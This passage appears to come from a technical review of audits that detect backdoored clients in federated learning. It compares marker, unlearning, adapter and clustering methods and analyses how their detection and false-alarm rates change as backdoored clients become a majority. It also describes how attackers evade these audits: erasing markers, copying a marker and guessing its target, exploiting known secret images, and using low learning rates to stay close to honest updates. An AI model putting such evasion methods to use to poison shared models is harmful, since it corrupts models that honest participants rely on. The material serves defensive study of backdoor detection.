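4. For each class $y$, the server calculates how much of the marker a client's model has kept:

$$\alpha_y=\frac{\text{marker images labelled } y \text{ that the model assigns to } y}{\text{all marker images labelled } y}$$

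5. The server flags the client if the largest $\alpha_y$ exceeds 95%. The class in question is the probable target.

The labels are random because the server doesn't know the attacker's target. With ten classes, each label, including the target, is on about 80 marker images.

The server also has to correct for batch normalisation, a step in many image classifiers that rescales values inside the network using running averages from the training data. Marker images produce different averages from the clients' images, so the server keeps both sets. It sends out the model with the clients' averages and switches to the marker averages when it tests the returned models.

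Li and colleagues found the opposite for backdoors with different targets, where a second backdoor weakened the first much more than ordinary training did. Their audit, Coward, plants a marker with a single target class and flags clients whose models have lost it.

1. The server takes 1,000 unrelated images, such as handwritten characters from the EMNIST collection, and assigns each kind of character to a fixed class of the clients' task.
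2. It adds a trigger, a slight warping, to copies of a fifth of the images and labels all the warped ones as class 8, which is ships in CIFAR-10.
3. It trains the global model on both sets for five iterations and sends it out.
4. When the models come back, the server measures the fraction of warped images that each one still assigns to ships.
5. It flags a client if this fraction is below 5%.

If the attacker's target is aeroplanes, the client's training teaches the model to assign unfamiliar images to aeroplanes. In BackdoorIndicator, this helps the model keep classifying the marker images labelled aeroplane as aeroplanes. In Coward, it makes the model less likely to classify the warped images as ships. The table shows both effects with made-up figures and includes a clean client that complicates the audit.

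| Client's model | BackdoorIndicator, largest $\alpha_y$ | Coward, warped images assigned to ships |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 40%, passes | 70%, passes |
| Backdoored, target aeroplanes | 98%, flagged | 1%, flagged |
| Clean, but calls most unfamiliar images cats | 100%, flagged | 60%, passes |

Neural networks often assign unfamiliar images to an arbitrary class with high confidence. If a clean model classifies every marker image as a cat, it correctly classifies all those labelled "cat", so BackdoorIndicator flags it. Coward accepts the same model as long as it still classifies warped images as ships, as in Li and colleagues' examples. If the model's bias toward cats overrides the marker, Coward also flags the clean client.

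### How well the markers work

Li and colleagues compared both audits with FLAME, the clustering audit, in rounds of ten clients, one of them backdoored. The clients' data differed greatly, and the trigger was a fixed spot pattern. Each cell shows the detection rate and the false positive rate.

| Clients' task | FLAME | BackdoorIndicator | Coward |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.0% / 37.5% | 93.0% / 31.0% | 99.0% / 9.6% |
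| CIFAR-100 | 5.0% / 32.8% | 76.0% / 43.6% | 98.0% / 8.6% |
| EMNIST | 9.0% / 32.1% | 96.0% / 45.6% | 98.0% / 8.3% |

Against stealthier attacks that used an almost invisible trigger and a lower learning rate, Coward detected 94.5% to 100% of backdoored clients and flagged fewer than 10% of clean ones. These attacks included Neurotoxin and Chameleon, both designed to make backdoors last longer.

The comparison somewhat disadvantages BackdoorIndicator, which works less well when the marker images are very unlike the clients' images. On CIFAR-10, both audits used handwritten characters as markers. In a separate test, Li and colleagues used CIFAR-100 images instead, and the false positive rate was 14.2% for BackdoorIndicator and 6.7% for Coward. On the CIFAR-100 task, with CIFAR-10 images as the marker, Li and Dai report a false positive rate of 15.8% for BackdoorIndicator, while Li and colleagues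 report 44.6%.

In their own CIFAR-10 experiments, Li and Dai tried 48 combinations of training method, trigger and starting round. BackdoorIndicator's detection rate ranged from 16.8% to 99.2%, and its false positive rate from 15.0% to 41.4%. FLAME detected at most 5.2% of backdoored clients and flagged about 44% of clean ones. The attackers used a low learning rate, which kept their updates close to the honest ones.

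A poisoned client is likely to pass Coward's check if its backdoor has the same target class as the server's marker, because the backdoor should then preserve the marker. Li and colleagues did not report results for this case. They fixed the attacker's target at class 0 and tried markers with every target from 1 to 9, all of which worked. With ten classes, an attacker who picks a target at random has a one in ten chance of matching the server's.

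Li and colleagues tested attackers who plant a copy of the marker in their models and guess its target. When the attackers changed their guess every round, Coward's detection rate fell from 100% to 62.5%. But the copied marker interfered with the attackers' backdoor, and the global model's attack success rate reached only 22.9%, compared with 91.2% without a defence.

### What a marker costs, and when it can be read

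Planting a marker takes little computation because the server does it once per round for all clients. Li and Dai got similar results with 10 and 200 training iterations. But using too few images for the marker causes false alarms. BackdoorIndicator flagged 53.2% of clean clients with 100 images, and Coward flagged 23.7% with 200.

BackdoorIndicator also reduces accuracy only slightly, provided the server penalises moving away from the original weights and corrects for batch normalisation. Across Li and Dai's 16 attacks that began in round 1,200, the global model's accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images averaged 86.9% with BackdoorIndicator and 87.2% without any defence. In a separate test, accuracy was 84.8% with the penalty at its default setting and 76.1% without it. With random noise as marker images, accuracy was 85.2% when the server used the clients' averages to correct for batch normalisation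 and 69.6% when it didn't.

In one of Li and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, accuracy was 90.5% with Coward and 92.1% with FLAME, even though FLAME excluded far more clean clients. Coward's marker is therefore a likely cause of the difference, which shrank to 0.2 percentage points in a test with a stealthier trigger. The marker is itself a backdoor, and Li and colleagues expect it to carry over partly to ordinary images. A server that uses Coward should check the finished model for this backdoor before releasing it.

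Neither marker has been shown to work in the first round. Li and colleagues started their main attacks in round 1,000, and Li and Dai started theirs in rounds 400, 800 and 1,200. BackdoorIndicator did worse against the earliest of Li and Dai's attacks. Its detection rate averaged 64% and its false positive rate 29% when attacks began in round 400, compared with 80% and 21% when they began in round 1,200.

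In a first round that starts from random weights, every client changes the model a great deal and may erase the marker, whatever data it has. BackdoorIndicator would then miss backdoored clients, and Coward would flag clean ones. Starting from a trained model might avoid this problem, since honest updates would be smaller. Attackers can also erase BackdoorIndicator's marker deliberately by training on clean data before they plant their backdoor, as Li and Dai describe.

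It is also unclear whether the markers would work in language models, which generally don't use batch normalisation. In Li and colleagues' tests, clean clients struggled to keep Coward's marker when the server did not switch the averages.

Like audits that look only at updates, both markers can miss a backdoor that an honest client inherited from a poisoned global model. Li and colleagues point out that BackdoorIndicator may even help such a backdoor persist, because it replants its marker images each round and some of them share the backdoor's target.

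### Making a client's model unlearn

*Identify Backdoored Model in Federated Learning via Individual Unlearning* (Xu, Zhang and Hu, 2024) presents MASA, which alters the models after the clients return them. Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss. MASA instead changes them to increase the loss on clean images, so that the model unlearns its task, and measures how fast the loss rises.

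Xu and colleagues argue that the weights carrying a backdoor are mostly inactive on clean images, so unlearning acts mainly on the remaining weights and a backdoored model loses its ability faster than a clean one. In a small test where two of six clients were backdoored, the backdoored models had much higher losses during unlearning on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

1. The server adds each client's update $\Delta_i$ to the global model $G$, but mixes in some of the round's average update $\bar\Delta$:

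$$\tilde w_i=G+\lambda\Delta_i+(1-\lambda)\bar\Delta$$

2. The server makes this mixed model unlearn a set of clean, labelled images and adds up the losses along the way.
3. It compares the total with those of the other clients in the round and flags any client whose total is unusually high.

The mixing is meant to help when clients hold different classes, since their models would otherwise unlearn at different speeds even without a backdoor. The clean images must overlap with the clients' task, because unlearning something unrelated would reveal nothing. Xu and colleagues suggest the server could produce these images with an image generator.

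MASA needs many such images. Kim, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning*, tested it with 500 and with 10, and developed a variant called SURA that works with 10. SURA repeats the unlearning step 12 times on the same ten images, then measures how much the loss $\mathcal L$ has risen from start to finish:

$$v_i=\mathcal L(\theta_{i,12},b)-\mathcal L(\theta_{i,0},b)$$

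Here $\theta_{i,0}$ and $\theta_{i,12}$ are the weights of client $i$'s mixed model before and after unlearning, and $b$ is the global model's set of batch normalisation averages. Unlearning changes these averages differently for each client, so the server resets them before each measurement.

The experiments used CIFAR-100 with 20 clients, 4 of them backdoored, and the mix of classes varied widely between clients. The six attacks included a fixed patch, the distributed backdoor attack (DBA), Neurotoxin and model replacement. SURA detected 95.2% of the backdoored clients and flagged 1.65% of the clean ones. For the other defences, Kim and colleagues report the average attack success rate.

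| Defence | Clean images | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 99.32% |
| FLTrust | 500 | 92.83% |
| MASA | 10 | 80.14% |
| AlignIns | 0 | 11.50% |
| SURA | 10 | 0.53% |
| MASA | 500 | 0.35% |
| Exact removal of the backdoored clients | 0 | 0.29% |

AlignIns stopped four of the attacks almost completely, and its average is high because it failed in some runs against the other two.

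Much of SURA's advantage comes from how the server measures the loss. Kim and colleagues compared three measurements after 12 steps, with thresholds set for the same false positive rate. Summing the losses over the steps, as MASA does, detected 42% of backdoored clients. Using only the final loss detected 84%, and also resetting the averages raised this to 94%.

SURA's settings did not transfer well to a different network on CIFAR-10, where the same settings left an average attack success rate of 26.13%. MASA did worse, at 48.65%, even with 500 images. SURA also depends on keeping the ten images secret. Attackers who knew the images and could adjust both the direction and the size of their updates reached an attack success rate of 94.91%.

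#### The last step still compares clients

The rise in loss, $v_i$, doesn't show by itself whether a model is backdoored. SURA converts it into a score relative to the round:

$$z_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{v_i-\text{median}(v)}{1.4826\times\text{MAD}}\right)$$

The server flags a client if $z_i$ exceeds 2.03. Kim and colleagues chose this limit from runs without attackers, so that about 2% of clean clients would exceed it. The limit is fixed, but the server recomputes the median and the spread from the clients in each round.

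Suppose a round has five clean clients with rises of 1.8, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1 and 2.2, and two backdoored ones with rises of 4.0 and 4.2. The median is 2.1 and the MAD is 0.2, so the backdoored clients score 6.4 and 7.1 and the server flags both. If two clients are clean, with rises of 2.0 and 2.1, and five are backdoored, with rises of 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1 and 4.2, the median is 3.9 and the highest score is 1.0, so the server accepts all seven.

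SURA can never flag more than half the clients, because everyone at or below the median scores zero. MASA also relies on each client's distance from the median. Both are therefore comparison audits, although they run a test on each model. Even these tests aren't fully separate, because the mixed model contains part of every other client's update. To audit a single model on its own, the auditor would have to leave out the mixing and know how much a clean model's loss rises at that stage of training.

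### Fitting an adapter to a frozen model

*LoRA as Oracle* (Arazzi and Nocera, 2026) proposes LoRAcle, an audit that uses no other client. The auditor freezes the model, trains a small LoRA adapter for each class, and examines each adapter's weights. The idea is that a backdoored model already has a shortcut to the target class, so an adapter for that class needs only a small change in a direction the model's weights already support.

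1. For each class $c$, the auditor trains an adapter to strengthen the model's assignment of certain images to $c$. It does this once with clean images of the class and once with artificial images that it generates from the model itself.
2. In one layer near the end of the network, the auditor compares the adapter's change $\Delta W_c$ with the frozen weights $W$:

$$E_c=\frac{\|\Delta W_c\|}{\|W\|}\qquad C_c=\frac{\langle W,\Delta W_c\rangle}{\|W\|\,\|\Delta W_c\|}$$

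$E_c$ is the relative size of the change, and $C_c$ is its cosine similarity to the frozen weights.

3. The auditor standardises both quantities across the classes, using the median and the MAD, and calculates $P_c=z_C(c)-z_E(c)$. The class with the highest $P_c$ is the suspected target.
4. If the clean and the artificial images lead to the same class, the auditor treats the result as reliable.

Arazzi and Nocera tested LoRAcle on four image datasets (MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the traffic signs of GTSRB) with four kinds of network. The triggers were a patch, a pattern blended over the whole image, and a warping of the image. LoRAcle identified the correct target class for 86.7% of backdoored models, compared with 80.0% for MM-BD, which needs only the model's weights, and 35.1% for Neural Cleanse.

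All the models in that test had a backdoor, so these figures are not detection rates. Checking for agreement in the fourth step is closer to a detection test. The two sets of images led to the same class in 69.7% of 89 backdoored models and in 25% of 48 clean ones. For clean models with ten classes, the figure was 41.7%. An auditor who flagged every client with matching results would therefore raise many false alarms.

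The test also needs a strong backdoor. In the main experiments, the attackers poisoned 20% of the training images. When they poisoned only 1% of CIFAR-10, the results matched for 46% of the backdoored models, about as often as for clean ten-class models. LoRAcle also did poorly against Narcissus, an attack in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. For three of the four networks, neither set of images led to the right class.

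Arazzi and Nocera tested only finished models, as the designers of the trigger searches did. To audit a round with 20 clients and ten classes, the auditor would have to train at least 400 adapters, but could then find inherited backdoors, as a trigger search can. Like Neural Cleanse, the audit would work only if most classes are not targets.

### What each verdict depends on

The five audits differ in the clean data they need and in the standard they apply.

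| Audit | Clean data for the task | Standard for the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| BackdoorIndicator | None, only unrelated images | Fixed: above 95%, or 85% for CIFAR-100 |
| Coward | None, only unrelated images | Fixed: below 5% |
| MASA | Yes, 500 images in its successful test | The other clients in the round |
| SURA | 10 images | The other clients in the round, with a fixed limit on the score |
| LoRAcle | A small set, although artificial images can replace it | The other classes of the same model |

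BackdoorIndicator and Coward can flag any number of clients in a round, including all of them. Both still detected most backdoored clients when those clients outnumbered the clean ones.

The thresholds for Coward and BackdoorIndicator came from experiments in which the researchers knew which clients were clean. Coward works with a fairly wide range of thresholds. In one test on CIFAR-10, raising the threshold from 5% to 20% left the detection rate at 100% but increased the false positive rate from 2.6% to 13.9%. BackdoorIndicator needed a lower threshold for CIFAR-100 because the marker fades more easily when there are more classes. For a new task, an auditor would have to either trust the published values or simulate a federation using its own clean data.

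## How do detection and false alarms change as the share of backdoored clients rises from none to all?

An audit with a fixed threshold gives a model the same result regardless of the other clients in the round. If the standard is based on the other clients instead, the result for the same model can change as the share of backdoored clients changes. Past some share, the standard describes a backdoored client rather than a clean one.

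### Trusting the larger group

Suppose the updates of 20 clients form two tight clusters, one of 14 and one of 6, and the server keeps the larger cluster, as FLAME does. If only the 6 are backdoored, the audit makes no mistakes. But if only the 14 are backdoored and the distances between updates are exactly the same, the server makes the same choice, keeping all 14 backdoored clients and flagging all 6 clean ones.

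If a rule uses only the distances between clients and the sizes of the groups, swapping which group is clean and which is backdoored doesn't change its verdict, so a correct verdict becomes a wrong one. Even with perfect clustering, a rule that flags the smaller group has a detection rate of 100% when fewer than half of the clients are backdoored and 0% when more than half are. The false positive rate rises from 0% to 100% at the same point. At exactly one half, the groups are the same size and the choice between them is arbitrary.

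Audits that don't use clustering can reverse in the same way. In *Defending Against Backdoor Attacks via Alignment Checking in Model-Contrastive Federated Learning*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) check whether most clients raise or lower each weight, and score each client by its agreement with the majority. Earlier rounds also count toward the majority, but each counts only as much as a single client. If 14 backdoored clients move a weight one way and 6 clean clients move it the other, it would take more than eight earlier rounds in the clean clients' direction to change the majority.

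Real clustering makes errors, and these can move the point of reversal. Let $a$ be the fraction of backdoored clients that land in the mostly backdoored group, and $b$ the fraction of clean clients that land in the other group. The two groups are equally large at a share of

$$s^*=\frac{b-\tfrac12}{a+b-1}$$

If $a=b$, the reversal comes at a share of one half. Clean clients with differing data are often more scattered than backdoored ones, which makes $b$ smaller than $a$ and the reversal earlier. With $a=0.95$ and $b=0.80$, it comes at a share of 0.40, where the detection rate drops from 95% to 5% and the false positive rate rises from 20% to 80%. It comes earlier still if the clean clients split into several groups. With $k$ clean groups of equal size, a single backdoored group becomes the largest once the share of backdoored clients exceeds $1/(k+1)$, which is 25% for three clean groups.

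*MUDGUARD* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) varied the share of attackers among the clients from 10% to 90% in an experiment on MNIST digits. With FLAME as the defence, the success rate of a patch backdoor jumped to 100% when attackers made up 40% or 50% of the clients. There was no such jump with versions of FLTrust and Zeno++, which both use clean data on the server to judge clients.

Detection and false alarms depend on the share of backdoored clients in each round. If the server picks clients at random, this share varies, so a clean majority in the whole population doesn't guarantee one in every round. If 30% of a large population is backdoored and ten clients take part in each round, backdoored clients are the majority in about 5% of rounds. At 40%, they are the majority in 17% of rounds and exactly half in another 20%.

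### Audits that flag a fixed number of clients

When no client is backdoored, every flag is a false alarm, and some audits raise flags by design. For example, k-means set to find two groups splits the clients even when all of them are honest, so a server that discards one group loses honest clients.

Dou and colleagues compared audits with no attackers and with 30 attackers among 100 clients. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, where the attackers used the distributed backdoor attack (DBA). The rates for 30 attackers assume that the published error columns are reversed, as the accuracies suggest. The last column is calculated from the other figures.

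| Audit | False positive rate, no attackers | False positive rate, 30 attackers | Detection rate, 30 attackers | Clients flagged, without and with attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 43% | 23% | 93% | 43 and 44 |
| FLDetector | 35% | 9% | 85% | 35 and 32 |
| FreqFed | 19% | 14% | 96% | 19 and 39 |
| FLTrust | 18% | 20% | 79% | 18 and 38 |
| DeepSight | 0% | 17% | 100% | 0 and 42 |
| BackdoorIndicator | 5% | 0% | 100% | 5 and 30 |
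| SafeFL-CL | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0 and 30 |

FLAME flagged about the same number of clients with and without attackers. Its false positive rate fell by almost half when the attackers joined because they replaced some of the clean clients among those flagged. DeepSight, which inspects the models before clustering them, flagged no clients in the round without attackers. In the round with 30 attackers, it flagged all of them and about 12 clean clients.

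If an audit flags a fraction $q$ of all clients, its rates at a share $s$ must satisfy

$$sD+(1-s)F=q$$

where $D$ is the detection rate and $F$ the false positive rate. An audit that flags 44% of clients when 30% are backdoored has a false positive rate of at least $(0.44-0.30)/0.70$, or 20%, even if it catches every backdoored client. FLAME's 23% is close to this minimum.

A cut at the median fixes $q$ at one half. Suppose the auditor has a score that ranks every backdoored client above every clean one, and flags the upper half. In a round without backdoors, it flags 50% of the clean clients. At a share of 0.3, it catches all the backdoored clients and flags 29% of the clean ones. It makes no errors only when the share is one half. Above that, there are more backdoored clients than flags, so the detection rate falls to 71% at a share of 0.7 and to 50% when all clients are backdoored. The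 auditor flags no clean clients in this range because, unlike a rule based on group size, the score ranks backdoored clients higher whatever their share.

*Efficient Backdoor Defense for Federated Learning with Partial Model Inspection* (Wilkerson, Lama and colleagues) describes an even stricter rule, based on each client's changes to the last layer's biases. To pass, a client's smallest change must be above the 75th percentile for the round, and its largest change below the 50th. At most about a quarter of the clients can meet the first condition, so the rule as written flags about three quarters or more of them, whatever share is backdoored. With 10% of the clients backdoored, it would wrongly flag at least 72% of the clean ones. Even if the first condition were looser, the second alone would flag about half the clients.

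### Audits with a fixed threshold

An audit that examines each client's model separately might catch 95% of backdoored models and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If errors on different clients are independent, neither rate changes with the share of backdoored clients. The table shows how this audit would perform in a round of 20 clients. The last column is the average number of backdoored clients that pass, divided by the average number of all clients that pass.

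| Share of backdoored clients | Backdoored clients caught, average | Clean clients flagged, average | Precision | Chance of catching every backdoored client | Backdoored share among accepted clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 0% | – | 0% |
| 0.1 | 1.9 of 2 | 0.9 | 68% | 90% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 5.7 of 6 | 0.7 | 89% | 74% | 2% |
| 0.5 | 9.5 of 10 | 0.5 | 95% | 60% | 5% |
| 0.9 | 17.1 of 18 | 0.1 | 99% | 40% | 32% |
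| 1 | 19 of 20 | – | 100% | 36% | 100% |

In a round without backdoors, the audit raises one false alarm on average, and the chance of at least one is

$$1-0.95^{20}\approx 64\%$$

When all 20 clients are backdoored, the audit catches 19 on average, and the chance of catching all 20 is $0.95^{20}$, or about 36%. The chance of a correct verdict on every client is about 36% at every share of backdoored clients, because each verdict is right 95% of the time whether the client is clean or backdoored.

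A high detection rate may not protect the global model, as the last column shows. At a share of 0.5, the audit removes nearly all the backdoored clients, and those it misses are averaged with many clean ones. At a share of 0.95, the one backdoored client that passes is averaged with only about one clean client. If all clients are backdoored and only one passes, its model becomes the new global model.

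The next table compares this audit with ideal versions of the other two rules. Each cell gives the detection rate and the false positive rate.

| Rule | Share 0 | Share 0.3 | Share 0.7 | Share 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the larger group, perfect clustering | – / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0% / – |
| Flag the upper half, perfect ranking | – / 50% | 100% / 29% | 71% / 0% | 50% / – |
| Fixed threshold, as in the example | – / 5% | 95% / 5% | 95% / 5% | 95% / – |

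The first row assumes that the clustering can return a single group when all the clients are alike. If it had to split them, it would also flag some clients when the backdoored share is 0 or 1.

### What makes the constant rates change

The example depends on independent errors and on a threshold that doesn't come from the round. A federated system can violate both assumptions.

#### Errors that clients share

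All the clients in a round start from the same global model, and they may also carry the same trigger. If a search misses that trigger in one client's model, it will probably miss it in the others. This may happen with Lelle's list of phrases if the list contains nothing similar to the trigger.

In the extreme case, the audit gives every client of the same kind the same verdict in a given round. Detection still averages 95% and false alarms 5%, but each round the audit flags either all the backdoored clients or none of them, and either all the clean clients or none.

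| | Independent errors | Fully shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of at least one false alarm among 20 clean clients | 64% | 5% |
| Chance of flagging all 20 clean clients | almost 0 | 5% |
| Chance of catching all 20 backdoored clients | 36% | 95% |
| Chance of missing all 20 backdoored clients | almost 0 | 5% |

An auditor who knows only the two average rates can't tell which column applies. Tests on separately trained models don't show which one does, because those models don't share a starting point as clients in one round do.

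Clients with different triggers are less likely to share errors. But even in DBA, all the pieces of the trigger lead to the same target class, so the clients' errors are still somewhat dependent.

#### A poisoned global model

If the global model already has a backdoor, honest clients may return models that still contain it after local training. Those models count as backdoored, so the share can jump to nearly 1 in a single round even if only a few clients planted the backdoor. Audits that check only updates miss inherited backdoors, so their detection rate would fall when the share is highest.

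#### Thresholds that move with the round

SURA tests each model separately but scores it by how far its result is from the round's median, relative to the spread. A backdoored model's score shrinks as the share of backdoored models grows, because they raise the median and increase the spread.

To estimate the size of the effect, suppose the clean clients' values follow a normal distribution and all backdoored clients have the same value, either 5 or 10 standard deviations above the clean average. In a round with many clients, the backdoored clients get the following scores.

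| Share of backdoored clients | Score, 5 standard deviations above | Score, 10 standard deviations above |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| 0.3 | 2.4 | 5.1 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 3.1 |
| 0.45 | 0.9 | 2.2 |

SURA's limit is 2.03. With the smaller gap, the audit catches all the backdoored clients at a share of 0.3 but none at 0.4, even though most clients are still clean. The false positive rate also falls, from about 2% in a round without backdoors to almost zero at a share of 0.4, because the shift that keeps backdoored clients from being flagged does the same for clean ones. Kim and colleagues tested SURA with 4 backdoored clients out of 20, a share of 0.2, where this problem is still small.

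### Systems built for a backdoored majority

MUDGUARD accepts the conclusion of the symmetry argument. Its server separates the clients into groups but doesn't decide which group is backdoored.

1. The server calculates an adjusted cosine similarity between every two updates, which means that it first subtracts each update's own average from its entries.
2. It represents each client by its row of similarities to the others and measures the Euclidean distance between rows.
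3. The clustering algorithm DBSCAN joins clients that lie within a set distance of one another. It needs no preset number of groups.
4. The server averages each group separately and returns each average only to the members of that group.

The clean clients thus build one global model, and the backdoored clients build another. In the full system, several servers carry out these steps on encrypted shares of the updates. To save computation, they use only the sign of each entry in an update.

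Wang and colleagues measured the attack success rate in the clean clients' models, on MNIST with 100 clients. For a patch backdoor, the rate stayed at or below 0.5% as the share of attackers rose from 50% to 90%. The edge-case attack relabels rare but natural inputs, in this case unusually written sevens labelled as ones. Its success rate was higher, rising from 3.0% to 9.3% over the same range, because the poisoned updates resembled clean ones more closely.

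With 60% of the clients running the patch attack on MNIST, MUDGUARD put 93.6% of the backdoored clients and 92.8% of the clean ones in the right group. The errors occurred mainly early in training, before the updates had moved apart. Wang and colleagues prove that a distance limit below $\sqrt2$ separates the two kinds of client if their updates are normally distributed. The default limit was 1, so the errors suggest that real updates aren't quite normally distributed.

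Calculating these figures required knowing which group was backdoored, so they are not the rates of an audit. If the server had used the same groups and trusted the larger one, the result would have nearly reversed. The larger group contained about 56 of the 60 backdoored clients and 3 of the 40 clean ones. By keeping these 59 clients, the server would have caught 4 backdoored clients and flagged 37 clean ones, a detection rate of about 6% and a false positive rate of about 93%.

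MUDGUARD also doesn't protect or warn clients in the backdoored group, so a client that was poisoned without its owner's knowledge gets back a backdoored model. If every client is backdoored, every model the server returns is backdoored too. As the share of backdoored clients rises, the clean group has less data to learn from. Between shares of 0.5 and 0.9, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by about 8 percentage points even in the comparison runs, which had only honest clients.

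*FL-PLAS* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) protects clean clients by leaving the final layers of every model out of the average, and reports low attack success with 90% of the clients malicious. The method does not flag any clients. The paper averages the attack success rate over only the clean clients' models, so the rate is undefined when every client is malicious.

MARS, by contrast, gives verdicts even when most clients are backdoored. Wan and colleagues assume that attackers can be a majority and that the server doesn't know their share. The audit can avoid the symmetry argument as long as attackers don't reverse the order of the energies, because it chooses the clean group by energy instead of size. For rounds without attackers, Wan and colleagues require only that the global model be as accurate as under plain averaging. This is weaker than requiring a low false positive rate, because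 an audit could meet it while excluding some honest clients.

A history of past rounds can also supply a direction, but according to *Backdoors Leave Structural Traces*, FedMAST stops using its history when the round as a whole lies too far from it. This could happen when all the clients have just become backdoored.

### Measured rates at each share

The table collects measured rates in order of the share of backdoored clients. It uses CIFAR-10 results unless it names another dataset.

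| Share | Audit and attack | Detection rate | False positive rate | Standard for the verdict | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | FLAME | – | 43% | Largest group | Dou and colleagues |
| 0 | BackdoorIndicator | – | 5% | Fixed threshold | Dou and colleagues |
| 0.1 | FLAME, spot pattern | 62% | 37.5% | Largest group | Li and colleagues |
| 0.1 | BackdoorIndicator, spot pattern | 93% | 31% | Fixed threshold | Li and colleagues |
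| 0.1 | Coward, spot pattern | 99% | 9.6% | Fixed threshold | Li and colleagues |
| 0.2 | FLAME, model replacement | 100% | 31% | Largest group | Wan and colleagues |
| 0.2 | FLAME, 3DFed | 2.5% | 56% | Largest group | Wan and colleagues |
| 0.2 | MARS, 3DFed | 100% | 0% | Group with lower energy | Wan and colleagues |
| 0.2 | SURA, six attacks on CIFAR-100 | 95% | 1.7% | Distance from the round's median | Kim and colleagues |
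| 0.3 | FLAME, DBA | 93% | 23% | Largest group | Dou and colleagues |
| 0.3 | BackdoorIndicator, DBA | 100% | 0% | Fixed threshold | Dou and colleagues |
| 0.6 | FLAME's clustering, patch | 86% | 10% | None, grouping only | Wang and colleagues |
| 0.6 | MUDGUARD, patch | 95% | 7% | None, grouping only | Wang and colleagues |

Detection and false alarms don't follow a steady trend across these rows. FLAME caught fewer backdoored clients at a share of 0.2, where the attack was 3DFed, than at 0.3, where it was DBA, because 3DFed is much harder to detect. BackdoorIndicator's false positive rate was 5% without attackers, 31% at a share of 0.1 and 0% at 0.3. A fixed threshold shouldn't make the rate rise and then fall as the share grows, so the change probably comes from differences between the experiments, such as the marker images and the clients' data. Below one half, the attack and the setting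 clearly matter more than the share.

The rows at 0.6 need particular caution because it is unclear how Wang and colleagues matched groups to labels. On the edge-case attack, which the table leaves out, they report that FLAME's clustering placed only 31% of backdoored and 32% of clean MNIST clients correctly. Swapping the two groups' labels would have raised these figures to 69% and 68%.

None of the experiments in the table had a round in which every client was backdoored, and the results for shares above one half measure separation, not an auditor's verdicts. The closest evidence for a central audit comes from MARS, BackdoorIndicator and Coward, which screen the submitted models without clean data for the clients' task and still worked with a backdoored majority in their designers' tests. MARS needs some clean clients in the round to form its second group, so its success with a backdoored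 majority doesn't carry over to a round with no clean clients. The designs of BackdoorIndicator and Coward don't require clean clients, so their detection rates should hold in such a round, but no experiment in the table tested this.

The trigger searches and most of the weight classifiers also lack results for different shares of backdoored clients. Their designers tested them on collections of finished models. With a fixed threshold, the verdict on each model doesn't depend on how many of the others are backdoored. The detection rates from those tests should hold at any share if federated clients' models resemble the finished ones and detection errors are independent.

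Even a published share can be ambiguous. *SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026), a review of distributed backdoor attacks (DBA), examined fifteen papers that use DBA to test an attack or defence. Four don't report how many clients run DBA, and eight don't specify whether those clients take part in every round or only when the server picks them. The difference can be large. In the review's own main experiments, 4 of 100 clients are attackers and the server picks ten clients at random each round, so about 65% of rounds contain no attacker.

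### Detection and attack success

Many papers report the global model's attack success rate instead of a detection rate. Wilkerson and colleagues say they focus on accuracy and attack success, although their method may exclude honest clients. On handwritten characters, with data that differed between clients, the attack success rate was 0.84% when 10% of clients were backdoored and 98.7% when 30% were. A rule that flags most clients in both cases can produce this result if, at 30%, it flags honest clients and misses backdoored ones.

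They also combined their filter with a second defence, which reverses the update to any weight on which too few of the remaining clients agree. With 30% of clients backdoored, the attack success rate was 1.5% with both defences and 99.89% with the second alone. The second defence doesn't affect which clients the filter flags, so the improvement doesn't show how many backdoored clients the filter catches.

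Lian and colleagues tested each defence against four attackers who used the same complete trigger. Each cell gives the fraction of malicious updates the defence accepted, then the attack success rate.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 1.0% / 0.2% | 5.2% / 9.4% |
| FLAME | 19.6% / 0.1% | 21.8% / 27.7% |
| FLTrust | 11.9% / 0.2% | 63.5% / 20.6% |
| Capped updates with added noise | 100% / 0.4% | 100% / 71.5% |

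On CIFAR-10, FLTrust accepted almost three times as many malicious updates as FLAME but left a weaker backdoor. FLTrust also reduces the influence of the updates it accepts. On MNIST, capping the updates and adding noise stopped the backdoor without excluding any clients, so this defence would have a detection rate of zero as an audit. The acceptance rates also don't show how many clean clients each defence rejected. Multi-Krum, which keeps the updates closest to the others, could reach a very low acceptance rate partly by rejecting most of the updates in a round.

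### More attackers or a split trigger?

Attack success can also rise with the share of backdoored clients even when the audit is unchanged, because more attackers submit more poisoned updates. Studies of the distributed backdoor attack (DBA) have tended to overlook this. The original experiments compared four attackers, each using part of the trigger, with one attacker using all of it. Later papers attributed the four attackers' better result to splitting the trigger.

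Lian and colleagues separated the two explanations by comparing three arrangements:

- one attacker with the complete trigger
- four attackers who all use the complete trigger
- four attackers who each use one piece

Each comparison used the same clients, with the same data, picked by the server in the same order. Going from one attacker to several, with the trigger unchanged, raised the attack success rate in every run. The average increase ranged from 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points across 30 combinations of dataset, model and other settings. The largest increases came with 14 attackers rather than four.

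Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points when attackers using the split and complete triggers had an equal chance to tune their training. Without equal tuning, the split trigger did up to 56 points worse on small networks. Splitting usually brought little or no benefit when the pieces were close together, as in the original attack, but the split trigger beat the complete one on CIFAR-10 and on traffic signs when the pieces were in the four corners of the image.

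How well the backdoor works depends on how many poisoned updates reach the average, not just on how many attackers there are. In a setting modelled on the original single-shot experiment, one attacker who submitted a poisoned update four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers who each submitted one. An audit can therefore reduce the number of poisoned updates in the average without changing the share of backdoored clients. Each comparison rests on only five runs, and the researchers added many of them after they had the main results, so the exact sizes of the effects are less certain than their direction.

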